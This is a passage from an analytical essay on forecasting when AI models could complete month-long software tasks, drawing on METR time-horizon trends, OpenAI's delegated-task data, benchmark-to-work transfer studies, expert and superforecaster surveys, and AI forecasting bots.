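| Starting point | Doublings to 167 hours | At 3.6 months per doubling | At 7 months per doubling |
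|---|---|---|---|
| 50%: 12 hours, February 2026 | 3.8 | 14 months (spring 2027) | 27 months (spring 2028) |
| 50%: 40 hours, November 2026 | 2.1 | 7 months (mid-2027) | 14 months (early 2028) |
| 80%: 4 hours, early 2026 | 5.4 | 19 months (late 2027) | 38 months (spring 2029) |

The two 50% starting points give dates within a few months of each other, and changing the doubling time shifts them by about seven months to a year. All four 50% dates are earlier than the range from 2025. They are earlier even with a seven-month doubling time because Claude Opus 4.6 was already above the original trend line.

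Measurement error in the starting point also affects the projected dates. If Claude Opus 4.6's true horizon was 5.3 hours, the bottom of its interval, the 50% date would be August 2027 at the fast rate and January 2029 at the slow one. If it was 66 hours, the top of the interval, the dates would be July and November 2026. The calculation doesn't assign a probability to any of these dates.

The answer also depends on who is doing the month of work. METR measures a task by how long it takes a skilled person who is new to the project. When Kwa and colleagues compared contractors with the people who maintained METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix the same problems. A maintainer's working month of 167 hours might therefore count as 835 to 3,000 hours on METR's scale. Reaching that would take another 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, which adds 8 to 15 months at the fast rate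 and 16 to 29 months at the slow one.

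## Testing whether benchmark results hold for real work

A time horizon of 167 hours on METR's suite would settle the forecast question, but it wouldn't show that a model could do a month of an engineer's job. That depends on transfer, the degree to which a benchmark result holds for work outside the benchmark. A forecaster needs to know how far a model's performance on real work falls short of its benchmark performance, and whether the gap is growing.

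Suppose a model's time horizon at work, meaning the length of tasks it can do, is always a tenth of its horizon in tests. The work horizon then reaches any given length 3.3 doublings after the test horizon does. That delay is 12 months if the horizons double every 3.6 months, and 23 months if they double every seven. Forecasters can still use the benchmark trend by adding the delay. But if the work horizon also doubles more slowly than the test horizon, the delay grows every year, and adding a fixed delay will not correct the forecast.

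### What the tests leave out

Witkin quotes METR's list of differences between its tasks and real ones. Besides being scored automatically, the tasks never involve cooperating or competing with other agents. Few require the model to conserve a limited resource, and very few penalize mistakes.

Benchmarks and real work also differ in context. Kwa and colleagues timed newcomers, so the person and the model both started without background knowledge. At work, the engineer may already know why an odd line of code is there, while the model has to find out. A task that takes that engineer two hours can therefore be much harder for a model than a two-hour task on METR's scale.

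Goals in real work are often unclear, and finding out what a client wants may be the hardest part of a project. Feedback can be slow, which leaves fewer chances to correct mistakes. A test suite can run in minutes, but it may take weeks to learn whether a research direction was good. Slow feedback also makes reinforcement learning harder to apply, as Newsroom America points out, so models may improve more slowly at this kind of work.

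More realistic tasks solve only part of the problem. Hundreds of experts helped build GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks that probably cost millions of dollars. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) nonetheless describes predicting job automation from benchmarks as a fundamentally flawed approach and uses GDPval as an example.

### Experts as judges

One way to test whether benchmark results hold for real work is to give a model a problem that experts have already worked on for months, and have those experts judge the result. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a "shadow evaluation" of this kind. Researchers at Princeton and their colleagues asked the people who wrote two unpublished AI papers for their main research questions. AI agents then had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of model use and computing to answer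 them. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents couldn't have trained on the results or found them online.

The original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly dropped them after trying them on poor or synthetic data. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and never fundamentally changed course. When AI reviewing tools pointed out problems, the agents mostly added caveats instead of fixing them. Both stopped with more than half of their model-use budget unspent. A short task with automatic scoring would rarely expose failures like these.

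Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate. The reviewers also knew an AI had written them, and may have preferred their own approach to the problem. Without papers from human newcomers who had the same six days, we can't tell how many competent people would have passed.

Models also did poorly on the judgment tasks in the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, where METR staff found none of the models' evaluation designs useful. Newsroom America reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Meeting METR's bar apparently doesn't require that its staff find a design useful.

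Forecasters can't calculate a doubling time from verbal ratings. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. A forecast about such work therefore has to rely on a few expert judgments or on records of what happens when people delegate it to AI.

### OpenAI's records of delegated tasks

Between March and October 2026, the share of delegated research tasks that agents at OpenAI completed without help rose from 23% to 46% for two- to four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% for four- to eight-hour tasks.

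OpenAI explained its method in an earlier report, in September. An AI agent classified each task as a success or a failure, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It left out tasks with an uncertain outcome, which could skew the success rate. Suppose 46 of 100 tasks with a clear outcome succeeded and another 25 were uncertain. The true success rate for all 125 could be anywhere from 37%, if all 25 failed, to 57%, if they all succeeded.

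Work that looks finished may also contain mistakes that take a lot of work to fix, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. If the classifier misses such mistakes, it overstates the success rate. OpenAI also updated its methodology between September and November, so forecasters shouldn't combine figures from the two reports into one series.

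The table combines OpenAI's breakdown by kind of work with two more figures from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Kind of task | Unaided success |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

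With differences this large, the overall rate can rise just because researchers delegate different tasks. The agents would succeed 36% of the time if a fifth of the tasks were monitoring and the rest were serving code, but 52% of the time if half were monitoring, without any improvement in the model. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that changes in delegation may explain part of the rise.

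The September report gives some reason to think that changes in the mix of tasks may have raised the success rate. In January, researchers used agents mostly to write research and infrastructure code. By August, they used agents notably more for technical help and for monitoring runs, the two kinds of task with the highest success rates in the table. But researchers had also begun to delegate higher-level work more often. If they gave agents harder tasks of the same length, the published rise would understate the models' improvement. OpenAI could separate these effects by recalculating the October rate with March's mix of tasks, or by running new models on a sample of old tasks.

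The unaided success rate also understates how useful the agents are to researchers. In the September data, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention, so people and agents together succeeded more than twice as often as agents alone. In an OpenAI survey of 101 of its research staff, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep their coding agents for three months. Working for the company that makes the agents could bias their answers, but a tool that often fails alone can still be valuable with help. The unaided rate is still the relevant one for forecasting month-long work by a model on its own.

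### Naam's comparison with METR's trend

Google published a similar chart, covering a single period, when it released its Gemini 4 Argon model. *The Real World vs the Graphs*, by the writer Ramez Naam, uses the two companies' charts to estimate the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time. The estimates are about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI estimate includes an upward adjustment because some failures may be due to ambiguous requests, impossible tasks or faulty tools.

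Naam compares these lengths with the 80% horizons that benchmarks would predict, which he calculates from ECI scores at about five points per doubling. The predicted horizon is 33 times as long as the one he finds at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one he finds at Google. That implies predicted horizons of nearly nine hours for OpenAI and just over six for Google.

These long horizons are projections from the index. On METR's chart, Claude Mythos Preview has an 80% horizon of four hours, which is 15 times Naam's figure for OpenAI. This comparison mixes companies and dates, but it suggests that the gap would still be large without the projection.

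A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If the gap stayed constant, real work would lag the benchmark by 18 months with a doubling time of 3.6 months, or by almost three years with a doubling time of seven months. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. He concludes that benchmark forecasts are wrong about both the current level of ability and its growth.

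### Two growth rates from the same data

Whether the gap is widening depends largely on the success rate one chooses. OpenAI's two results for each month are just enough to fit the logistic curve that METR uses, written here as

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *β*(ln *h* − ln *t*),

where *h* is again the 50% horizon and *β* the steepness. Each bin covers a range of lengths, so its geometric midpoint can stand for the whole bin. For tasks of two to four hours that is √(2 × 4), or 2.83 hours (170 minutes). For tasks of four to eight hours it is 5.66 hours (339 minutes).

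In March, the odds of success were 0.299 (23% divided by 77%) in the shorter bin and 0.149 in the longer one. Doubling the length halved the odds, so *β* was 1. The odds would be one, or 50% success, for a task 0.299 times as long as 170 minutes, which is 51 minutes. They would be four to one, or 80% success, for a task a quarter of that length, which is 13 minutes.

In October the odds were 0.852 and 0.538. They fell by only 37% when the length doubled, so *β* was 0.66 and the curve was flatter.

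| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 50% horizon grew within the range of METR's estimates, but the 80% horizon, calculated from the same four numbers, grew very little. The odds of success rose 3.6-fold on the longer tasks and 2.9-fold on the shorter ones. When we extend that pattern to tasks of a few minutes, the improvement almost disappears.

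But the 80% horizons, calculated at 13 and 16 minutes, lie far outside the two bins, as the shortest tasks in the data take two hours. March's 50% horizon is also outside the bins, but much closer. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) similarly warns that horizons calculated from a benchmark's overall score can be badly wrong when they are far from the benchmark's median task length. It encourages using results on individual tasks where possible.

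The 80% horizon is sensitive to small changes in the data. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes, with a doubling time of under eight months. At 37%, it would have been 9.5 minutes, shorter than in March. The 50% horizon would have varied only from 126 to 139 minutes.

OpenAI's results on shorter tasks are the proper check. If the two fitted curves are right, success should have risen by the following amounts.

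| Length of task | March, on the curve | October, on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 77% | 81% |
| 30 minutes | 63% | 73% |
| 1 hour | 46% | 63% |

If agents completed 85% of half-hour tasks in October, for example, their 80% horizon would be over 30 minutes and most of the apparent stagnation would disappear. But Naam's 16-minute estimate already includes an upward adjustment, so the success rates OpenAI reported would give a horizon shorter than the fitted curve's. The evidence that the 80% horizon is short therefore looks stronger than the evidence that it doubles every 19 months.

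The 50% and 80% horizons have also diverged in METR's own results. In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had a much longer 50% horizon than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but its 80% horizon was slightly shorter, at 27 minutes compared with 32. A few months later, Mythos Preview reached four hours at 80%. METR had revised its suite in between, but the revision can't plausibly explain such a large increase. A forecast that the 80% horizon would stay flat for several years would have been badly wrong.

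### How much of the gap comes from the clock

Much of Naam's gap may arise because METR and OpenAI measure human time differently. METR times people new to the code, who took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers in the small comparison described earlier. Naam accepts that this difference could be as much as tenfold. If OpenAI's estimates describe researchers who already know the code, dividing by ten reduces the gaps from 33 and 41 times to about three and four times. Using the full range of 5 to 18 gives gaps of about two to eight times.

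That correction applies only if OpenAI's estimates describe insiders. The September report refers to the time "a human" would take, which could also mean a skilled outsider. OpenAI could resolve this by timing both insiders and newcomers on a sample of the delegated tasks. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether the gap is mostly a difference in units or a real weakness of the models.

The gap is also smaller at 50% success. Todd's index-based estimate of 30 to 40 hours is 14 to 18 times OpenAI's 133 minutes, about half of Naam's ratio. The difference in familiarity could explain this entire gap.

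Some observers draw much more optimistic conclusions about AI's abilities from evidence inside the companies. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, written before Naam's article, cites METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had become about twice as fast. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.) This is consistent with OpenAI's data, because agents that usually fail alone can still speed up researchers who step in to help. A low unaided success rate is therefore poor evidence that AI has little effect on research.

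For the month-long software task, OpenAI's data suggest later dates than METR's trend. Going from 133 minutes to 167 hours takes 6.2 doublings, or 31 months at five months each, which gives May 2029. At 80% success, the same doubling time gives the summer of 2030, while the 19-month doubling time gives 2041. The 2041 date has little support because it comes from extending two curves far outside their data and then continuing the result for over 14 years. The 2029 date deserves more weight, but if OpenAI's hours measure how long an insider would take, it is the date for a harder task than the one in the forecast question.

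### From code to finished products

A forecaster can also check whether people accept AI's work after it passes a benchmark's tests. Human maintainers rejected about half of the AI-written pull requests (proposed changes to a program) that had passed SWE-bench's tests, for reasons that included poor code quality and failure to follow a project's conventions. SWE-bench scores therefore overstate how often a model produces a change that a project would accept, even if every test is sound.

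Accepted code may still not lead to more finished software. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads didn't rise to match. A likely reason is that people still have to decide what to build, review the code and find users. Releases may also have become larger, which a count wouldn't show. Either way, a forecast that used growth in coding activity to predict growth in useful software would have been far too high.

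### A trial with 153 novices

A randomised trial can separate the effect of AI from the choices of the people who use it, which the studies so far can't fully do. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to carry out laboratory procedures either with language models or with the internet alone. Language models already did very well on biology benchmarks, which gave some reason to expect that they would clearly help the novices.

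Only four of the 77 people in the group with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the other group (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance. The group with language models had somewhat higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62.

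The trial is good evidence that models with high benchmark scores didn't turn novices into competent laboratory workers in mid-2025. It is much weaker evidence that the models gave no help, because the interval is wide enough to include both some harm and a large benefit. It also can't show what the models of late 2026 would do. Only nine people finished the sequence, so even a doubled success rate would have been hard to detect. A future trial would need more participants or an outcome that more of them can reach.

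## Asking experts, forecasters and AI systems

Forecasters don't always have a trend to extend. For example, METR has only verbal ratings of how well models design evaluations. No benchmark covers every occupation, so a date for when AI could do all of them has to rest on judgement. A trend can also break, perhaps because developers run short of computing power or a government restricts training. Forecasting when AI could do the month-long software task therefore also takes judgement about how likely METR's trend is to continue.

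Asking many people brings in more knowledge than one forecaster has. But the resulting forecast depends heavily on whom the organisers ask, how they word the questions and how they combine the replies.

### How to question a panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed the same group about AI since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the design of the panel, known as LEAP. It began with 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. The institute wanted people whom policymakers would be likely to consult.

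It puts the same questions to about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Most of the superforecasters earned the title by ranking in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence agency. The superforecasters have a record of accurate forecasts, though mainly about geopolitics, whereas the institute chose the experts for their standing in their fields.

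Panelists give a probability for an event that either happens or doesn't. For a quantity, they give quantiles, which show their uncertainty in a way that a single best guess would not. When asked what share of American working hours generative AI would assist in 2030, the median expert gave 18% as the 50th percentile and 9% as the 25th, which means the expert saw a 75% chance that the share would be at least 9%.

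Panelists also see a recent figure, which gives them a better starting point than a wild guess, but any error in it can carry over into their forecasts. The figure for working hours was 2%, and a later version of the same study raised it to about 4.1%. A panelist who reached 18% by expecting a ninefold rise would have answered about 37% with the later figure.

Finally, panelists explain their answers, and the experts' explanations average 92 words. The explanations help an organiser tell whether two people disagree about AI or just read the question differently. The organiser can also show them to everyone and ask the question again, as in a Delphi panel.

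### Combining the answers

Suppose five people estimate the probability that a public model will have a 50% horizon of 167 hours by the end of 2027. They answer 2%, 10%, 30%, 40% and 60%. The mean is 28% and the median, the middle answer, is 30%.

Another method is the geometric mean of odds. The organiser converts each probability to odds, multiplies the five odds together and takes the fifth root:

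(0.020 × 0.111 × 0.429 × 0.667 × 1.5)^(1/5) ≈ 0.25.

Odds of 0.25, or one to four, correspond to a probability of 20%. The next table shows what happens if the most sceptical person answers 0.1% instead of 2%.

| Method | Lowest answer 2% | Lowest answer 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 28% | 28% |
| Median | 30% | 30% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 20% | 12% |

The mean hardly changes, although the sceptic's odds have gone from 49:1 to 999:1 against. The geometric mean of odds gives that difference a lot of weight, which is useful if the sceptic has a good record with small probabilities, and harmful if they typed a tiny number without much thought. A single answer of 0% would reduce the geometric mean to zero. For a panel of unknown skill, the median is the safer choice.

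None of these methods makes full use of independent evidence. Suppose two people start from even odds, and each finds separate evidence that favours an event by nine to one. Together their evidence favours it by 81 to one, a probability of about 99%, but all three methods return 90%. An organiser could correct for this by pushing the combined forecast further from 50%. That would be risky with forecasts about AI, because many forecasters look at the same few charts, so their evidence is far from independent.

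Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that respondents to one long-running survey give three points for each milestone, each pairing a year with a probability. To estimate a date, an analyst fits a continuous curve to each person's points and then combines the curves, and both steps require judgement. A respondent who gives 10% within 10 years, 25% within 20 and 45% within 50 has not stated a median date, so the median comes from the fitted curve and would change with a different type of curve.

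A range for the typical expert also leaves out disagreement between experts. Murphy and colleagues found that each expert's own uncertainty accounted for 49% of the total variation in LEAP's forecasts, and disagreement between experts for the other 51%. Including the disagreement therefore roughly doubles the variance and makes the range about 1.4 times as wide.

### Every task or every occupation

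The survey that Adamczewski discusses is run by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues since 2016. The fourth round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the group emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to people who had published at any of six venues in 2023. It received 2,052 responses (10%) and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The respondents answered in December 2024, so even the newest figures predate the large gains from reinforcement learning in 2025.

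AI Impacts asks some respondents when "high-level machine intelligence" will exist, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains that other respondents are asked about the "full automation of labor", which arrives when all occupations are fully automatable. In the definition VentureBeat quotes, an occupation is automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than people. The table gives the years by which respondents collectively saw a 50% chance.

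| Survey | Respondents analysed | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | About 2060 | 2164 | About 104 years |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The order of the dates makes little sense. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation too. The group's two dates are therefore inconsistent, although no respondent necessarily contradicted themselves, because different people answered the two questions.

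Sarma and colleagues describe full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. The need for deployment would explain a delay, but the question is about when occupations become *automatable*, not when employers automate them. Some respondents may have overlooked this distinction. Others may picture a short, self-contained piece of work when they read "task" and a person with responsibilities when they read "occupation". Portfolio reports that AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large but thinks the different definitions and wording may contribute.

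The wording changes the date by 56 years, whereas the every-task date has moved by only 19 years since the survey began, from 2061 to 2042. Sarma and colleagues estimate that even different framings of the same definition change the date by 10 to 15 years. It would therefore be a mistake to quote 2042 as the year AI researchers expect machines to surpass people. The direction of change is more informative, because AI Impacts keeps the questions nearly identical and both dates have moved earlier in each of the last two rounds. Part of the sharp fall in 2023 could reflect a different sample, since the survey expanded that year from two publication venues to six, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. But the dates fell again in 2024, when the survey still covered six venues.

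Low response rates are another worry. A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that only 15% had responded in 2023, and that researchers unconcerned about AI's risks may have ignored the invitation. AI Impacts checked for such bias and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, but within each group, those who answered could still hold different views from those who didn't. Researchers at leading AI companies are probably underrepresented too, because their employers publish less than they used to. If they expect faster progress than academics do, the survey's dates are too late.

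People who know how to build AI aren't necessarily good at forecasting it. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* notes that AI experts surveyed in 2022 didn't expect AI to write simple Python code until about 2027, but it may have been able to by 2023.

### What LEAP's panelists expect

LEAP uses a more detailed definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system is compared with human performance in 2025 and must cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

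In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do agree by then, the median expert gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100, and their median year, on the same assumption, was 2047.

People often quote the 2050 date without its condition. Multiplying the conditional probabilities by 80% gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall chance passes 50% only in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the 80% and the dates are medians of separate answers.

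LEAP's definition excludes physical work, which should make it easier to meet than AI Impacts' "every task". Yet LEAP's date is later, even though its panelists answered 16 months after AI Impacts' respondents and had seen much stronger models. Different respondents and the stricter conditions may explain the discrepancy, but it is another reason not to put dates from different surveys on one trend line.

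Using the panel's own verdict to settle a question avoids having to test every occupation, but it can confuse readers. The institute asked experts what share of panelists would choose "rapid" to describe the AI situation in 2030, and the average answer was 23%. Murphy and colleagues reported this as a 23% chance of a rapid scenario by 2030. The institute corrected the wording after criticism, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*. If every expert were certain that 23% of panelists would choose "rapid", they would give almost no chance to a majority choosing it.

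The same survey included two questions about METR's 80% time horizon, which was 1.5 hours when the survey opened.

| Median forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year of 80% success on software tasks of eight hours or more | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

The experts' two answers are hard to reconcile. If the time horizon grows from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, it will double about every seven months, which matches METR's original trend. But if it then took until 2030 to reach eight hours, its doubling time would be at least 29 months. Progress would have to slow to a quarter of its earlier speed or less as soon as 2026 ended.

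Some panelists may expect such a slowdown, while others may never have compared their own answers. An organiser could find out by showing panelists the doubling time their answers imply and letting them revise. The target is also harder than an eight-hour horizon, because tasks of "eight hours or more" include some that are much longer.

Nobody asked the panel about month-long tasks, but its forecasts for eight-hour tasks can be extended. Going from an 80% horizon of eight hours to one of 167 hours, about a month of work, takes 4.4 doublings. Starting from the middle of 2028, the year the superforecasters gave for eight hours, the horizon would reach 167 hours in late 2029 if it doubled every 3.6 months, or in early 2031 if it doubled every seven. Starting from the middle of 2030, the year the experts gave, it would get there in late 2031 or early 2033.

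LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can also show whether individuals change their minds. For example, 264 experts and superforecasters forecast AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, then did so again nine months later. The second forecast was within one level of the first for 74% of them, while 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one level.

### Metaculus and other crowds

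On 8 May 2026, while the LEAP survey was still open, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. (Naam gives four hours for the same model.) The public's median forecast for the end of the year was already out of date, and the experts' was nearly out of date. On a platform such as Metaculus, someone who had answered in April could have changed their forecast that afternoon. Platforms also score people when questions resolve, so they can identify those with good records.

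These advantages are weaker for questions about AGI. Sarma and colleagues point out that the field has few resolved forecasts, so a forecaster's good record usually comes from other subjects. Forecasters may also be predicting whether anyone will run the test, as with Metaculus's "weakly general AI" question.

Participants also choose which questions to answer, and people who expect AGI soon may be more drawn to questions about it. Some participants will copy the crowd's current forecast if they can see it, so a thousand forecasts may contain far fewer than a thousand independent opinions.

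A small group's forecast can depend heavily on one person's answer. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, participants estimated the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The five AI specialists who answered gave 9%, a wider group of 12 to 15 experts gave 3%, and about 30 superforecasters gave 1%. If the specialists' figure is a median, it is the answer of the middle person among the five.

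### AI systems as forecasters

Language models can answer forecasting questions too, and Metaculus tests them against people. A team of professional forecasters beat a team of the best bots in each of four quarterly tournaments from mid-2024 to mid-2025, and the difference was statistically significant in three of them. The professionals led by about 11 points in the first tournament and 20 in the last. In May 2026 they were still ahead of every individual bot on Metaculus's leaderboard, and led the best model by about 16 points.

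Bots have looked better in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to the public. In spring 2026, Metaculus's own bot, built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, came 33rd of 1,130 entrants, in the top 3%. But it also ranked 33rd among the 54 entrants who forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions, so most of the other regular participants beat it.

An AI system has since won one of these seasonal cups. This is consistent with the professionals' lead, partly because the contests test different things. The leaderboard compares models in a standard setup, while a cup entrant can use a much better harness that searches the news repeatedly and combines several forecasts. In autumn 2025, the five best bots with such harnesses beat a simple bot by 5 to 11 points per question. A gain of that size would close between a third and two-thirds of a 16-point gap on the same scale.

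Averaging forecasts cancels some individual errors, so a team of professionals can be more accurate than almost all of its members. An AI system could therefore beat every individual in a forecasting cup and still lose to such a team. Luck also strongly influences who wins a single season, so several high finishes by the same system would be stronger evidence of skill than one win.

Metaculus projects, by extrapolating from its leaderboard, that simple bots will overtake professionals around June 2027. The Forecasting Research Institute made a similar projection from its own test, ForecastBench, and got November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The two tests use different questions, and only the bots on Metaculus's leaderboard get current news.

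Some researchers have claimed that AI already matches the best human forecasters, but they mostly tested it on questions whose answers were already known. A model may have learned an answer in training or found it in a search result with the wrong date. Phan and colleagues, for example, reported in 2024 that a model slightly beat the human crowd on 177 past Metaculus questions. The model was ahead only after they statistically adjusted its probabilities, and they didn't adjust the crowd's. Another researcher found that the result didn't hold on a different set of questions.

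A bot that beats professional forecasters on next month's news may still be poor at predicting AI capabilities several years ahead, since few such questions have resolved. Models also learn from what people have already written about AI. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) collected answers from 241 models about the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. It warns that the answers probably reflect training data, including published polls of experts, and developers' choices in aligning the models. Averaging such answers with an expert survey may therefore count the same experts' views twice.

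## Turning the evidence into a dated probability

Trends, transfer tests and expert panels all suggest different dates for the month-long software task. To get a single probability, a forecaster can split the problem into separate inputs, give each a range, and add up the combinations that meet a deadline. If a model's horizon doubles steadily,

months to wait = *d* × log₂(*R* × *g* / *h*),

where *d* is the doubling time in months, *R* the required horizon in hours and *h* the current one. The transfer gap, *g*, is how many times longer a model's horizon is in tests than at work. The fifth input is the chance that the trend changes, which would alter *d*.

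The forecast question sets *R* at 167 hours on METR's scale. The question is not about real work, so *g* is 1. The other inputs need judgement.

A reasonable *starting level* is 35 hours, the middle of Todd's estimate for November 2026. Since Todd converted it from Anthropic's internal index, the range should be wide, say 17.5 to 70 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 was at 12 hours in February. Extending that to November gives 29 hours if the level doubles every seven months and 68 hours if it doubles every 3.6 months, both inside that range.

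The same two *doubling times*, 3.6 and 7 months, can serve as the limits for future growth, with 5 months in the middle.

The *transfer gap* matters only for the broader question of when a model could do a month of an engineer's real work. Todd's estimate is about 16 times the 50% horizon in OpenAI's records, but METR timed its tasks using newcomers, which could explain the entire difference. The gap could therefore be a factor of 1 to 16, with 4 as a middle value.

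### How long a horizon is enough

A forecaster who asks about a job instead of a test score also has to choose the level of performance required, and experts can disagree widely about that level. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, as part of the research for *AI 2027*, a widely discussed scenario of very fast progress. Such a system could do any coding task that an AI company's best engineer can do, 30 times as fast. The company could also run 30 copies of it for every human research engineer, using 5% of the company's computing power.

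Lifland thought this would require a horizon of 10 years on METR's scale, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic thought 1.5 months would be enough, with an interval from 16 hours to two working years. At their median doubling time of 4.5 months, horizons would take 28 months to grow from 1.5 months to 10 years, and more than five years to grow from the low end of Lifland's interval to the high end.

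Part of this disagreement is about transfer. Lifland estimated six months for real work timed with the best and most motivated people, then raised the figure to 10 years to convert it to METR's scale, which amounts to a twentyfold transfer gap. A forecaster who adopts the 10-year figure and then adds a separate delay for transfer would count the same gap twice.

Despite their different thresholds, both forecasters' models gave a median of 2027. One reason is that Lifland gave a 45% chance, and Jurkovic 40%, to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. They argued that going from one-month to two-month tasks might require less progress than going from one hour to two. The first *n* doublings then take

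4.5 × (1 − 0.9^*n*) / 0.1 months.

| Required horizon | Doublings from 15 minutes | Steady growth | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |

With superexponential growth, the gap between the two thresholds shrinks from 28 months to 8. But the formula implies that AI systems will reach a horizon of any length, even a million years, within 45 months. The data available in 2025 couldn't establish such a curve, so much of the forecast's early date came from an assumption about the curve's shape. In May 2025 Lifland revised this forecasting model's median from 2027 to 2029. Lifland and Jurkovic later found a coding error that had moved the median of a second model from the same forecast by about nine months.

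At the end of 2025 the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, released a new model that forecasts when AI will reach "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut the 80% time horizon required for this milestone from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removed 1.6 doublings from his forecast, or about six months at his new four-month doubling time, without any new measurement of what the job requires.

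By August 2026 the project preferred to work from "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift was 2, that the excess over 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponded to an uplift of 20. The excess therefore had to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. The required level is easier to understand than a horizon of several years, but the starting level is harder to measure. The wait would be 33 months if uplift was really 1.2, and 13 months if it was 4, as an Anthropic staff survey suggested.

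The project's model can also use revenue. It fits a curve to the leading AI company's yearly revenue at each level of capability, then uses a guess about how much revenue a company with an Automated Coder would earn. Revenue is easy to count, but it depends on prices and on how much computing power the company reserves for customers. The project gives uplift the most weight.

### If compute grows more slowly

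Whitfill and colleagues modelled what would happen to time horizons if AI companies could no longer expand their computing power as quickly. In their model, a horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, and developers improve the algorithms by running experiments, which also need compute. Horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. From these assumptions it follows that

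growth rate of horizon = *c* × growth rate of compute,

where *c* is a constant. If compute grows half as fast, horizons take twice as long to double.

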